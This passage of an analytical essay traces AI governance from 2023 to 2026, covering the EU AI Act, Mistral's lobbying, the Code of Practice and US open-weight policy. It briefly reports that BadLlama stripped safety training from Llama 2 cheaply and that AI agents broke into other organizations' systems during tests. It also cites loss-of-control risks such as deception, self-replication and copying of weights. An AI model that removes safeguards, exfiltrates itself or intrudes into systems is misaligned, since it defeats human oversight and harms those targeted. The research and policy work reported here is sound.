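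Open-source advocates and venture investors were more concerned about costly rules. In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. Marc Andreessen had earlier compared AI executives who asked for regulation to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition. Both men also had commercial interests. Meta was giving away its Llama models, which a licensing system might have restricted, and Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a company that sells AI models to businesses, also criticized the focus on existential risk at the Bletchley summit.

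The two groups of critics also expected different results, with investors fearing heavy regulation and AlgorithmWatch fearing too little. Bristow and colleagues point out that a company might call for rules on hypothetical future systems to avoid rules on the ones it already sells. That would explain AlgorithmWatch's complaint, but it weakens the investors' complaint, since few small companies build the systems such rules would cover.

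The claim that these warnings are advertising is plausible, but it is hard to tell advertising from sincere belief. Altman wrote the warning that Blumenthal later read out in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed. Hinton said he left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. Kayser-Bril observes that even the nuclear industry never advertised its capacity for catastrophe, and treats the novelty of the tactic as a sign of cunning, but it could as easily be a sign that some AI executives meant what they said. A company can also profit from a sincere warning, and Bristow and colleagues note that academics with nothing to sell can promote corporate interests without intending to.

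### Whether the warnings distracted anyone

The claim about distraction is easier to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Each participant saw either no headlines or five on a single topic, which was catastrophic risk, immediate harms such as bias, or benefits. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Across the three studies, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

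The headlines about catastrophe raised worry about catastrophe. Ratings of AI's capability to cause one rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Worry about immediate harms did not reliably fall, and in the first study the capability rating for these harms rose by 0.18 points. The main contrary result came from the second study, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run (P = 0.051). The third and largest study instead found a statistically insignificant rise of 0.11 points. Its participants also considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had seen.

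This is good evidence about what people think shortly after reading five headlines, but much weaker evidence about governments. A survey respondent can worry more about every risk at once, but a ministry that assigns ten officials to loss of control cannot also assign them to discrimination in hiring. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention as an open question. Hoes was also careful when summarizing the study for the University of Zurich, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

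In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme. To mobilize the public, they advise campaigners to talk about jobs and mental health instead. If warnings about extinction influenced governments in 2023 without persuading many voters, they probably did so through scientists and executives who had access to officials.

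In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the distraction argument from editorials and interviews. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while pushing for self-regulation, allows companies to steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws about systems that do not yet exist. A further premise is that these effects, if real, distract from present harms. For each effect, they asked whether it had happened, whether existential-risk talk had caused it and whether it would be a distraction.

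Swoboda and colleagues found little support for most of this argument. Funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT's success was a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. Executives were prominent in AI policy, but executives usually are, and those in tobacco and energy had used their prominence to play down risks. Politicians had also kept working on present harms. Biden's order covered bias, fraud and job losses as well, and in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues did concede that some trade-offs were real. For example, someone worried about present harms might fund work to remove bias from training data, which might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

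Swoboda and colleagues show that present harms stayed on the agenda, but not how much more governments would have done about them if extinction had never come up. They accept that the Bletchley summit emphasized existential risk, and call this normal for an international meeting. Much of their evidence that interest in AI ethics held up comes from a single earlier analysis of search trends and funding. They also cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues take this as a sign that OpenAI was not trying to promote talk of danger, but it would also fit a company that wanted to choose which dangers officials heard about. One of the team, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter.

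On the other side, *AI Safety* (2024) bases its argument on the wording of the European AI Act. In 2021 the drafters used "safety" mainly to mean the safety of people. By December 2023, according to the paper, they used it more to mean the safety of AI itself. This change in wording is weaker evidence than the loss of a legal duty.

Even if the warnings had proved a distraction, governments might still have been right to pay attention. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023), a philosopher who once directed a Cambridge center on existential risk, answered the *Nature* editorial with a rule from risk management that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and Price suggested that rate as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk to the whole species. He anticipated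 the objection that his rule would forbid almost anything if someone imagined a large enough disaster, and replied that the probabilities experts gave for an AI disaster were far from tiny. In a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5 percent.

Müller and Spielkamp distrust such numbers. They argue that a poll about an unprecedented event collects opinions rather than observed frequencies, such as those from repeated coin flips. They add that multiplying even a 1 percent chance by all future generations gives a figure large enough to override every present concern, including human rights. This is a strong objection to letting extinction outrank everything else, but it does not refute Price's more limited point that the possibility deserves serious attention. People could support a reporting duty and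 a voluntary code without believing more than that.

### What senators heard

The Senate hearings that began with Altman show how the warning fared alongside other ideas from industry. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyzes 15 hours of testimony from six "Oversight of AI" hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, sorting statements by theme. The paper's text counts ten of sixteen participants as industry representatives, but its appendix lists 21 witnesses. The appendix classifies eight of them only as technology industry, including Altman, Amodei, Brad Smith of Microsoft and William Dally of Nvidia, and lists five more with a second or former tie to the industry. The other eight came mostly from universities and the media.

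Leach identifies three assumptions that industry witnesses made and senators adopted. One is that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman said that OpenAI's tools might one day help cure cancer, but that its current systems could not. Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without the caveat. People without products to sell also held this belief. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and a leading voice on loss of control, estimated the value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more.

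Another assumption is that nobody can stop AI. Dally told senators that the genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, yet he said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." Loss of control had reached the agenda, but the belief that AI was inevitable had already ruled out a pause as a remedy.

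The remaining assumption, which Leach calls AI nationalism, is that American AI companies advance American values and interests. Dally asked senators to balance concerns about security and abuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the Communist Party's values, and wanted AI that strengthened open societies. The race narrative therefore appeared in the same hearings as the warnings about control, and some companies promoted both.

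Leach quotes typical passages but does not report how often each idea came up or what senators believed beforehand. Coons may have needed no persuading, since the race with China had been a theme in Washington for six years. Leach also starts from the view that AI models only copy patterns and never learn, and so treats the shared beliefs as misunderstandings.

Altman told the senators that no new law should stop innovation by smaller companies, open-source models or researchers working at a smaller scale. This fits poorly with the theory that OpenAI wanted rules to crush small rivals. Leach interprets the statement as an appeal to the American dream by a firm with little real interest in small business. That may be right, but a company that wanted every developer to need a license would not say this.

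### Safety as a reason to wait

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes how a company can warn of danger and still avoid binding rules. It builds on the work of the legal scholar Tim Wu, who wrote in 2003 that programmers could design software to avoid a law, much as accountants design tax shelters, while firms that wanted to change a law mostly lobbied. Yew and Judge argue that safety techniques can now also help change the law, by steering legislators toward voluntary standards.

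Their clearest case concerns evaluations, the tests that developers run for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability. These promises are only credible if the tests work, so the companies present the tests as rigorous. But when governments consider legislation, the companies emphasize how new the science of evaluations is. OpenAI called it "nascent" in a 2023 submission to a US agency. Amodei called the science's immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early" when writing about SB 1047, a California bill on the largest models.

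Both descriptions could be accurate, because a test can be the best one available and still be too crude to write into law. But together they support voluntary commitments whether the tests are good or bad. Yew and Judge compare the approach to backburning, in which firefighters deliberately burn land to deprive a wildfire of fuel. They add that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI help fund outside research on evaluations, and that the British safety institute often keeps its results private. This may make it hard for outsiders to tell whether the voluntary system works.

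Alignment methods can reassure officials in a similar way. Anthropic's Constitutional AI uses AI systems to supervise other AI systems according to written principles. Yew and Judge found European Parliament documents stating that the method "ensures" that a model follows its rules, though no one has shown that it does. They worry that such language makes human oversight seem unnecessary and makes it unclear who is liable when something goes wrong.

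Their evidence is mostly what companies wrote and what would follow if lawmakers believed it. They do not argue that evaluations or alignment methods fail to protect people, or show that a legislature dropped a rule because of them. Still, their theory fits the history of SB 1047 better than the theory about crushing small rivals does. According to the AI Now Institute, the bill would have imposed basic documentation and review on the largest companies for a very narrow class of advanced models. This was close to the kind of costly rule, affordable only to the leading laboratories, that the small-rivals theory says they wanted, yet large parts of the industry fought it. OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic told Newsom that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it might burden California's AI companies and hinder innovation in a competitive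 global market. He also objected that it ignored smaller models that could prove just as dangerous.

By then, the laboratories had supplied both the warning about loss of control and several of the ideas that would compete with it. Altman had cited a Chinese AGI project when seeking public money in 2017, and in 2023 he asked the Senate to license powerful models and signed the extinction statement. Amodei also signed it, and later urged tighter chip controls to keep China behind. Their companies popularized the term "frontier AI," which can refer to the most dangerous models or to the ones that win a race. When officials later shifted their focus from control to competition, they could keep taking advice from the same people.

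## 2023 to 2026: national champions and the European AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a law about uses of AI. It would ban a few uses and impose strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. General-purpose models, which can do many different jobs, did not clearly fit this scheme. In 2022, France proposed extending the Act to them. Eighteen months later, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for these models, as Kraus recounts in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (2025).

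### Mistral and the French reversal

In the meantime, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and in April 2023 three former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta had founded Mistral, a Paris company that builds language models. By June it had raised €105 million, and it soon became France's leading candidate for a national champion.

Mistral also had an unusually good connection to the French government. Its co-founder Cédric O was a founding member of President Emmanuel Macron's party and had been secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022. He became a shareholder in Mistral and an adviser to it, and *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) uses him as an example of the revolving door between government and industry. O left office around the time that France proposed that the AI Act cover general-purpose models, so the proposal was presumably developed while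 he was the responsible minister. In 2023 he warned that the Act "could kill Mistral" if complying with it cost too much.

In June 2023, O also helped organize an open letter from more than 150 executives, including the heads of Siemens and Renault. They warned that the European Parliament's version of the Act would harm Europe's competitiveness and "technological sovereignty". They objected in particular to heavy rules that would apply to foundation models (the large models on which companies build other products) regardless of how they were used.

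Kraus thinks Mistral helps explain the French reversal, but Macron had been supporting start-ups since 2017 and may not have needed much persuading. Donald Trump's return to office, often cited as the reason governments lost interest in AI safety, came too late to explain the reversal.

### The joint paper

By autumn 2023, EU negotiators were close to a compromise with stricter duties for more powerful models. In November, France, Germany and Italy rejected it. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) called this a U-turn made "under pressure from their domestic AI companies". Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reports that the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in a joint paper, instead of what they considered untested norms. Developers would publish standard information about their models and face no sanctions at first.

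The German company with the most at stake was Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg developer of language models. Two weeks before the paper became public, the company announced more than $500 million in funding from investors including Bosch, SAP and the owner of the Lidl supermarkets. Its chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, wanted the law to regulate applications of AI but not the underlying technology. Robert Habeck, Germany's economy minister, welcomed the investment and said Europe would gain little from having the best regulation if it had no AI companies.

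The companies' arguments and the governments' paper overlap on three main points.

| Point | What the companies argued | What the three governments wrote |
|---|---|---|
| What to regulate | The executives opposed rules on foundation models regardless of use. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wanted the Act to remain a product safety law. | The Act should regulate applications of AI and not the technology as such. |
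| Cost to European firms | O warned that high compliance costs could kill Mistral. | European companies needed room to "emerge". |
| Europe's place in the world | The executives warned of damage to competitiveness and technological sovereignty. | Europeans should "carry our voice and values in the global race of AI". |

The governments' position closely matches that of the companies, which made several of these points first. But the governments went further than the executives in resisting binding rules. In the June letter, the executives accepted broad principles in law and a dedicated regulator, whereas the joint paper proposed codes without initial sanctions. The similar language shows that the governments and companies agreed, but not that one copied the other.

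OpenAI, Google and Microsoft argued for regulating uses instead of models before Mistral and Aleph Alpha did. OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, and Google and Microsoft argued that the heaviest duties should fall on companies that put a model to a high-risk use. Kraus suspects that lobbying by firms much richer than Mistral helped to turn policy away from risk. European start-ups were a new and more sympathetic beneficiary of the same argument.

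Although written in the name of European companies, the joint paper would also have directly benefited American ones by sparing OpenAI and Google from binding rules. An earlier proposal would have bound only the largest providers, which were mostly American. According to The Decoder, the three governments worried that this would reduce trust in smaller European providers, so they asked for the same voluntary approach for everyone. If they had only wanted to protect domestic firms, the earlier proposal would have served them better, since it put the burden on foreign rivals. Perhaps they expected Mistral and Aleph Alpha to become large providers themselves.

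### What the Act kept

Despite opposition from the three governments, negotiators from the Parliament and the member states agreed in December 2023 on two levels of binding rules for general-purpose models. These rules became a chapter of the final Act in 2024.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the models from theft and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a level that probably only GPT-4 and perhaps one or two other models had reached by late 2023. The Commission can add models below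 this threshold, and a company can argue that a model above it should not be included.

Developers that release a model under a free and open license and publish its parameters are exempt from most of the documentation the Act requires. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary, and the exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk. This was useful to Mistral, which had released its first models openly, but would not help once the company trained a large enough model.

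The Act's preamble mentions loss of control when it explains systemic risk, and repeats the Bletchley declaration's wording on control and alignment. The articles on systemic risk do not mention it. Governments had endorsed this concern at Bletchley without taking on any obligation. A few months later it was in the text of a binding law, even though three of the EU's largest members had spent those months trying to keep models that pose such risks out of it.

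The final Act was still weaker in one respect than the version the Parliament adopted in June 2023, which would have required every provider of a foundation model to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy. In the final Act, only providers of the most capable models have a comparable duty. Smaller developers gained the most from this change, so the national-champion argument may have had some effect. But the exempt models were also the least likely to escape human control.

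### Mistral's agreement with Microsoft

On February 26, 2024, less than four weeks after the member states approved the final text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft would offer Mistral's models to customers of its Azure cloud service and invest €15 million. On the same day, Mistral released Mistral Large, its most capable model so far, without publishing the model's parameters.

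The announcement embarrassed politicians who had defended Mistral as Europe's independent alternative to American companies. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act, suggested that the story of a European champion had been a front for American lobbying. The Commission said it would examine the agreement.

Microsoft's investment was too small to support the strongest version of that charge. Investors had valued Mistral at about $2 billion in December 2023, so €15 million would buy less than 1 percent of it, and Britain's competition regulator later found that Microsoft had not gained material influence over the company. A deal in February also doesn't show who directed Mistral's lobbying the previous autumn. But the deal does weaken the argument about sovereignty, because if Mistral needed an American cloud to reach its customers, sparing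 it from regulation would not by itself make Europe independent. In September 2025, the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral and became its largest shareholder, which gave the company a much better claim to be European.

In September 2024, Andrulis said that having a European language model was no longer enough of a business, and Aleph Alpha turned from competing on models to software that helps governments and firms use AI, including other companies' models. Competition from much larger developers is a simpler explanation for this change than the Act, whose rules on general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, though expected compliance costs might have discouraged investors before then.

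### What the Code of Practice requires

The AI Act leaves the details of how to assess a systemic risk to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and published in July 2025 after consulting companies, researchers and civil society groups. Signing is voluntary, but it is one way for companies to show that they comply with the law. France, Germany and Italy had wanted a code of conduct in place of binding rules, and the EU now uses one to help implement the Act's binding rules.

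The Code's safety and security chapter names four risks that providers of the most capable models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines loss of control as the risk that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed among the sources of this risk.

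A company that signs the chapter promises to do roughly the following:

1. Before release, write a framework that defines levels of risk and what level is acceptable.
2. Test the model for dangerous capabilities and tendencies, usually with help from outside evaluators.
3. Add safeguards, and hold back or restrict the model if the remaining risk is unacceptable.
4. Send the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, a report that justifies the decision to release.
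5. Report serious incidents on a fixed schedule. A company has five days to report a serious security breach, and the Code explicitly includes cases in which a model copies its own parameters out of the company's systems.

The Code still lets a company set its own acceptable level of risk, but its promises are far more specific than those in the voluntary G7 code of 2023.

By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the Code, along with Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Companies that do not sign must show in another way that they meet the same legal duties.

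By signing, Mistral accepted a detailed version of the kind of rules that O had said could kill it, and weeks later it raised more than a billion euros. The final rules were lighter than the ones O had criticized, so his warning about those may have been reasonable, but the company could clearly tolerate duties on loss of control.

Birhane and colleagues report that the Code became weaker at each stage of drafting, until protections for human rights were optional. Loss of control stayed on the mandatory list. If corporate pressure shaped the Code, it seems to have weakened protections for human rights more than protections against loss of control. One possible reason is that several of the largest signatories already had internal policies on dangerous capabilities, so this part of the Code extended work they were already doing.

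### Simplification

After 2024, European companies and politicians increasingly described the Act as a threat to competitiveness. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had warned in a report for the Commission that regulation was holding back European innovation. In early 2025, the Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. France had questioned the directive well before Trump's election. The Swedish prime minister called for a pause in the Act's rollout. In July 2025, Mensch and other executives of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year delay to the rules on high-risk uses and general-purpose models. They wrote as members of the EU AI Champions Initiative, which the American venture capital firm General Catalyst had organized.

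The Commission refused to delay the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025. That November, it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems as part of a wider package to simplify digital law. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a consumer advocacy group, called this a "deregulate to accelerate" strategy (Euronews, 2025). He warned that a biased model might deny someone a loan without the person ever knowing.

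The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on July 27, 2026. It postponed the main high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and policing. It delayed the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, to August 2028. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the law also softened a duty to train staff in using AI, gave smaller companies more relief and removed machinery from the main high-risk scheme. But it banned AI that produces sexual images of children or of identifiable people without their consent.

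Lawmakers postponed some of the Act's rules, but not the duties on the most capable models. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it on August 2, 2026, as originally planned. A timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, confirms both dates. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists loss of human control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must now address.

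The new law did make one cut that affects these models, removing the Commission's power under the original Act to formally approve a code of practice and make it valid throughout the EU. Lawmakers reasoned that codes have limited legal effect anyway. The change closed off one way of giving the Code more legal weight, but did not alter the duties in the Act itself. In other respects the new law strengthened supervision, since the AI Office can now also oversee many of the products that a developer builds on its own models.

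The delay was due to late technical standards as well as concerns about competitiveness. Companies were supposed to comply with the high-risk rules by following these standards, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026. For general-purpose models, the Commission could point companies to the Code instead. This difference may explain better than lobbying does why the high-risk rules were delayed and the general-purpose rules were not. Birhane and colleagues nevertheless cite reports that the Commission uncritically adopted industry's call to simplify. Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the Act too strict, makes nearly the opposite complaint in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). She recognizes the language of competitiveness in the debate but finds the changes "more cosmetic than real".

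Critics of the 2023 extinction warnings had feared that attention to future catastrophe would crowd out present harms such as bias. By 2026, European law did give duties for the most capable models priority over those for AI used in hiring and lending. But the missing standards are enough to explain that priority, and both sets of duties remain in the Act.

### Enforcement in 2026

The AI Office could now demand documents, test models and fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the evaluation unit had only 36 people. On August 24, the office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their special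 duties.

By then, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. On September 11, the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for the companies to get their advanced models under control, and that the Commission could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission later asked both companies how many incidents had happened and what they had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

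Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents at all, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), and by late November the Commission was still gathering information. Signatories of an open letter that Uuk summarizes complained that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations.

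### How much the champion argument changed

The champion argument easily passes the test of adoption, since three governments put it in a joint paper and lawmakers cited competitiveness and innovation in the 2026 law. Its origin is mixed. The idea of backing domestic firms is much older than AI, and American companies had already argued for regulating uses of AI, but O and Mensch attached these ideas to one company that French officials wanted to succeed.

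The case that commercial framing displaced concern about loss of control is weak. The Commission's 2021 proposal included no duties for general-purpose models. By 2026, the largest developers were legally required to assess and reduce systemic risk, a code listed loss of control among those risks, and a regulator was asking developers about it. Commercial framing may have limited how much these duties grew.

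Cause is harder to judge. France reversed its position after Mistral was founded and O gave his warnings, so the timing is consistent with industry influence. But by then ChatGPT had made the technology's commercial value clear to every government, and France might have wanted a national champion even without being lobbied by one. The Trump administration also lobbied against the Act, so it is difficult to attribute the later delays to European companies alone. The executives' July 2025 request is more informative because it covered both sets of rules, and they got a delay only where standards were late. This suggests that their argument worked best when officials had another reason to accept it.

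The champions argue in their defense that Europe cannot govern a technology it does not produce. Macron made this point in December 2023, days after negotiators agreed on the Act, warning that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer made or invented. The argument has some merit, since a regulator without a domestic industry has fewer experts to hire and depends on foreign companies for information. Companies can also withhold their products from a market whose rules they dislike. The EU has since begun to subsidize large computing centers, known as AI gigafactories, partly for such reasons.

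But the defense is a better argument for investing in European companies than for exempting them. A shortage of experts is a reason to train and hire them, and weaker disclosure rules would leave officials knowing even less. The EU's large market also gives it power, which is why American developers signed its Code and have to answer its questions. The signatories of the open letter to EU leaders even argued that fully enforcing the rules on frontier AI would benefit European companies.

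## 2023 to 2026: open models presented as a source of security

The European AI Act placed lighter duties on open models, on the view that openness helps researchers and small firms. In Washington, officials first saw openness as a proliferation problem. In 2023, they worried about what people would do with open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. By 2025, the White House wanted more of these models, provided they were American.

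### A release that nobody can undo

In February 2023, Meta shared a language model called LLaMA with approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted its weights online. That June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the leak could help people commit fraud, write malware and harass others. In July, Meta itself published the weights of the next version, Llama 2. Within months, Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and two colleagues reported in *BadLlama* (2023) that they had removed the safety training from one Llama 2 model for less than $200, leaving its general abilities intact.

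In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) later explained why developers can do so little about this. Once a model's weights are published, users can retrain it for purposes the developer never intended. The developer cannot withdraw it, because people who have a copy can pass it on. And since the model can run on a user's own computer, the developer may never learn what it is doing there.

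This matters for loss of control as well as misuse. If a model began to act against its users' wishes, the developer of a closed model could try to shut it down everywhere, while the developer of an open model could shut down only its own copies.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 acknowledged that open weights could benefit innovation but warned of "substantial security risks, such as the removal of safeguards within the model". Biden told the Commerce Department to study the benefits and risks and recommend a policy.

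### Meta's case and Meta's interest

On July 23, 2024, Zuckerberg made the security case for open weights in an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Meta released Llama 3.1, then its most capable model, the same day.

He was frank about what Meta would gain. Apple's control over phones had limited what Meta could build, and he did not want to depend on a competitor's closed AI in the same way. If other developers adopted Llama, their tools and improvements would make it cheaper and better for Meta too, as had happened when the company shared its data center designs. Because Meta did not sell access to its models, giving them away did not undercut its revenue. He accused several closed providers of lobbying governments against open source to protect their own revenue from selling access.

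Zuckerberg wanted Llama to become the industry standard, and said it would have to stay open "generation after generation" to get there, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing*. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, had objected in 2023 that Llama 2 was not open source, because Meta restricted its use. For example, companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission.

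The essay makes three main claims about security.

Zuckerberg distinguished intentional from unintentional harm, and he included loss of control in the second category, noting that models might copy themselves or pursue a goal to humanity's detriment. He argued that open models would be much safer against unintentional harm because many people could scrutinize them, as they do open-source software.

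The security argument for open models is stronger for discovering misalignment than for containing it. Researchers outside the big laboratories need weights to study how a model works internally, and NTIA credited Llama 2 with helping research on training models from human feedback. But containing misalignment is harder than fixing ordinary software. When someone finds a security hole in Linux, its maintainers publish a patch and users install it. A researcher who finds that a model deceives its users usually cannot point to a line of code to fix, and the developer cannot make people replace the copies they already have.

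When the risk is misuse, outside scrutiny of a model can help attackers as well as defenders. Defenders can adapt an open model to find holes in their own systems, while attackers can study it for ways to manipulate closed models with similar properties. *BadLlama* also showed that people can deliberately remove an open model's safeguards, and no amount of outside review can prevent that.

Zuckerberg argued that America's adversaries would steal closed models anyway, because they are good at espionage, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies are poorly protected. In his view, keeping weights private would mainly deprive start-ups and universities.

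This argument has some force when the adversary is a state with capable spies. But a criminal gang or a lone attacker usually can't steal a model from a leading laboratory, and publishing the model gives it to them for free. Zuckerberg answered that larger institutions with more computing power could use AI to hold small attackers in check, as Meta does on its social networks. That may work for spam, where missing some messages does little harm, but it is much less reassuring for biological weapons, where one successful attack could be a catastrophe.

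When applied to loss of control, the theft argument shows only that a closed laboratory might also lose control of a copy of its model. That is a reason to improve security, but the developer of an open model still has no way to recall it.

Zuckerberg argued that American open models should set the world's standard. He said the United States might not lead at all if it restricted itself to closed development, and that a strong open ecosystem would give America and its allies a lasting advantage.

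An American standard could protect users from a foreign developer who hides a backdoor or political censorship in a model. It would not protect them from other people who misuse models, because a criminal can retrain an American model as easily as a Chinese one. A misaligned model is also no safer for being American, unless American developers test their models more carefully.

### The Commerce Department's report

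NTIA published its report a week after Zuckerberg's essay. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, watch for warning signs and prepare to act.

The conclusion depended heavily on a concept called marginal risk. Officials counted a danger against open weights only if it met three conditions:

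1. It was greater than the danger from comparable closed models.
2. It was greater than the danger from other technology, such as search engines.
3. It went beyond what models already available for download made possible.

This is a sensible way to avoid blaming open models for every harm that AI can do, but it makes restrictions hard to justify in time, as NTIA admitted. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so proof that a model should have stayed private may come only after its release.

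NTIA's report barely analyzes loss of control, even though NTIA adopted the definition of a dangerous model from Biden's order, which included the evasion of human control through deception. When officials assessed risks to public safety, they considered only cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They noted briefly that malicious actors might make highly capable systems harder to control. They also asked, but did not try to answer, whether open weights helped safety research more than they added "new misuse or control risks".

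In a section on geopolitics, NTIA warned that China and other "countries of concern" could use American model weights for military purposes and so get around the chip controls. Officials also hoped that American open models would attract foreign developers, strengthen alliances and let the United States set global norms. They suggested that Washington and its partners coordinate on "creating a narrative" about the benefits of American open models, to encourage developing countries to adopt them. In the press release, NTIA (2024) described its policy as "embracing openness", which is considerably more favorable than the report's finding.

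Meta's essay could hardly have caused this outcome. NTIA had begun its consultation in February 2024 and received 332 comments, many from people with no models to sell. Meta also had allies who wanted open models for their own reasons. The Open Technology Institute, a nonprofit that promotes fair access to technology, welcomed the report in *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance* (2024). Public Knowledge, a consumer group, highlighted the lack of evidence for restrictions.

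### Llama for the military, and DeepSeek for everyone

On November 1, 2024, news broke that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an older Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta's terms banned military use, and the company called this use unauthorized, but it could not stop it. Three days later, Meta exempted American national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, from the ban. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, argued for publishing more open models on the grounds that democracies had an interest in American ones succeeding over Chinese ones.

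NTIA had assumed that many American open models were better than most closed models from other countries. The Chinese company DeepSeek overturned that assumption on January 20, 2025, when it published R1, a reasoning model that rivaled leading American systems. The release caused what CyberScoop called a panic in US markets. Transformer reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, took R1 as proof that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order, which Sacks said had "hamstrung American AI companies".

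Companies reacted quickly too. That month, Zuckerberg told investors that there would be a global open-source standard and that it should be American for "national advantage". Altman admitted that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness, and in August the company released its first open-weight language models since 2019.

Congress initially drew a different lesson. In April 2025, the House Select Committee on China called DeepSeek a "profound threat", according to SiliconANGLE's *China’s DeepSeek labeled national security threat in bipartisan House committee report* (2025). The committee worried about data flowing to China and about DeepSeek's use of American models in training. It wanted tighter export controls to slow Chinese AI companies.

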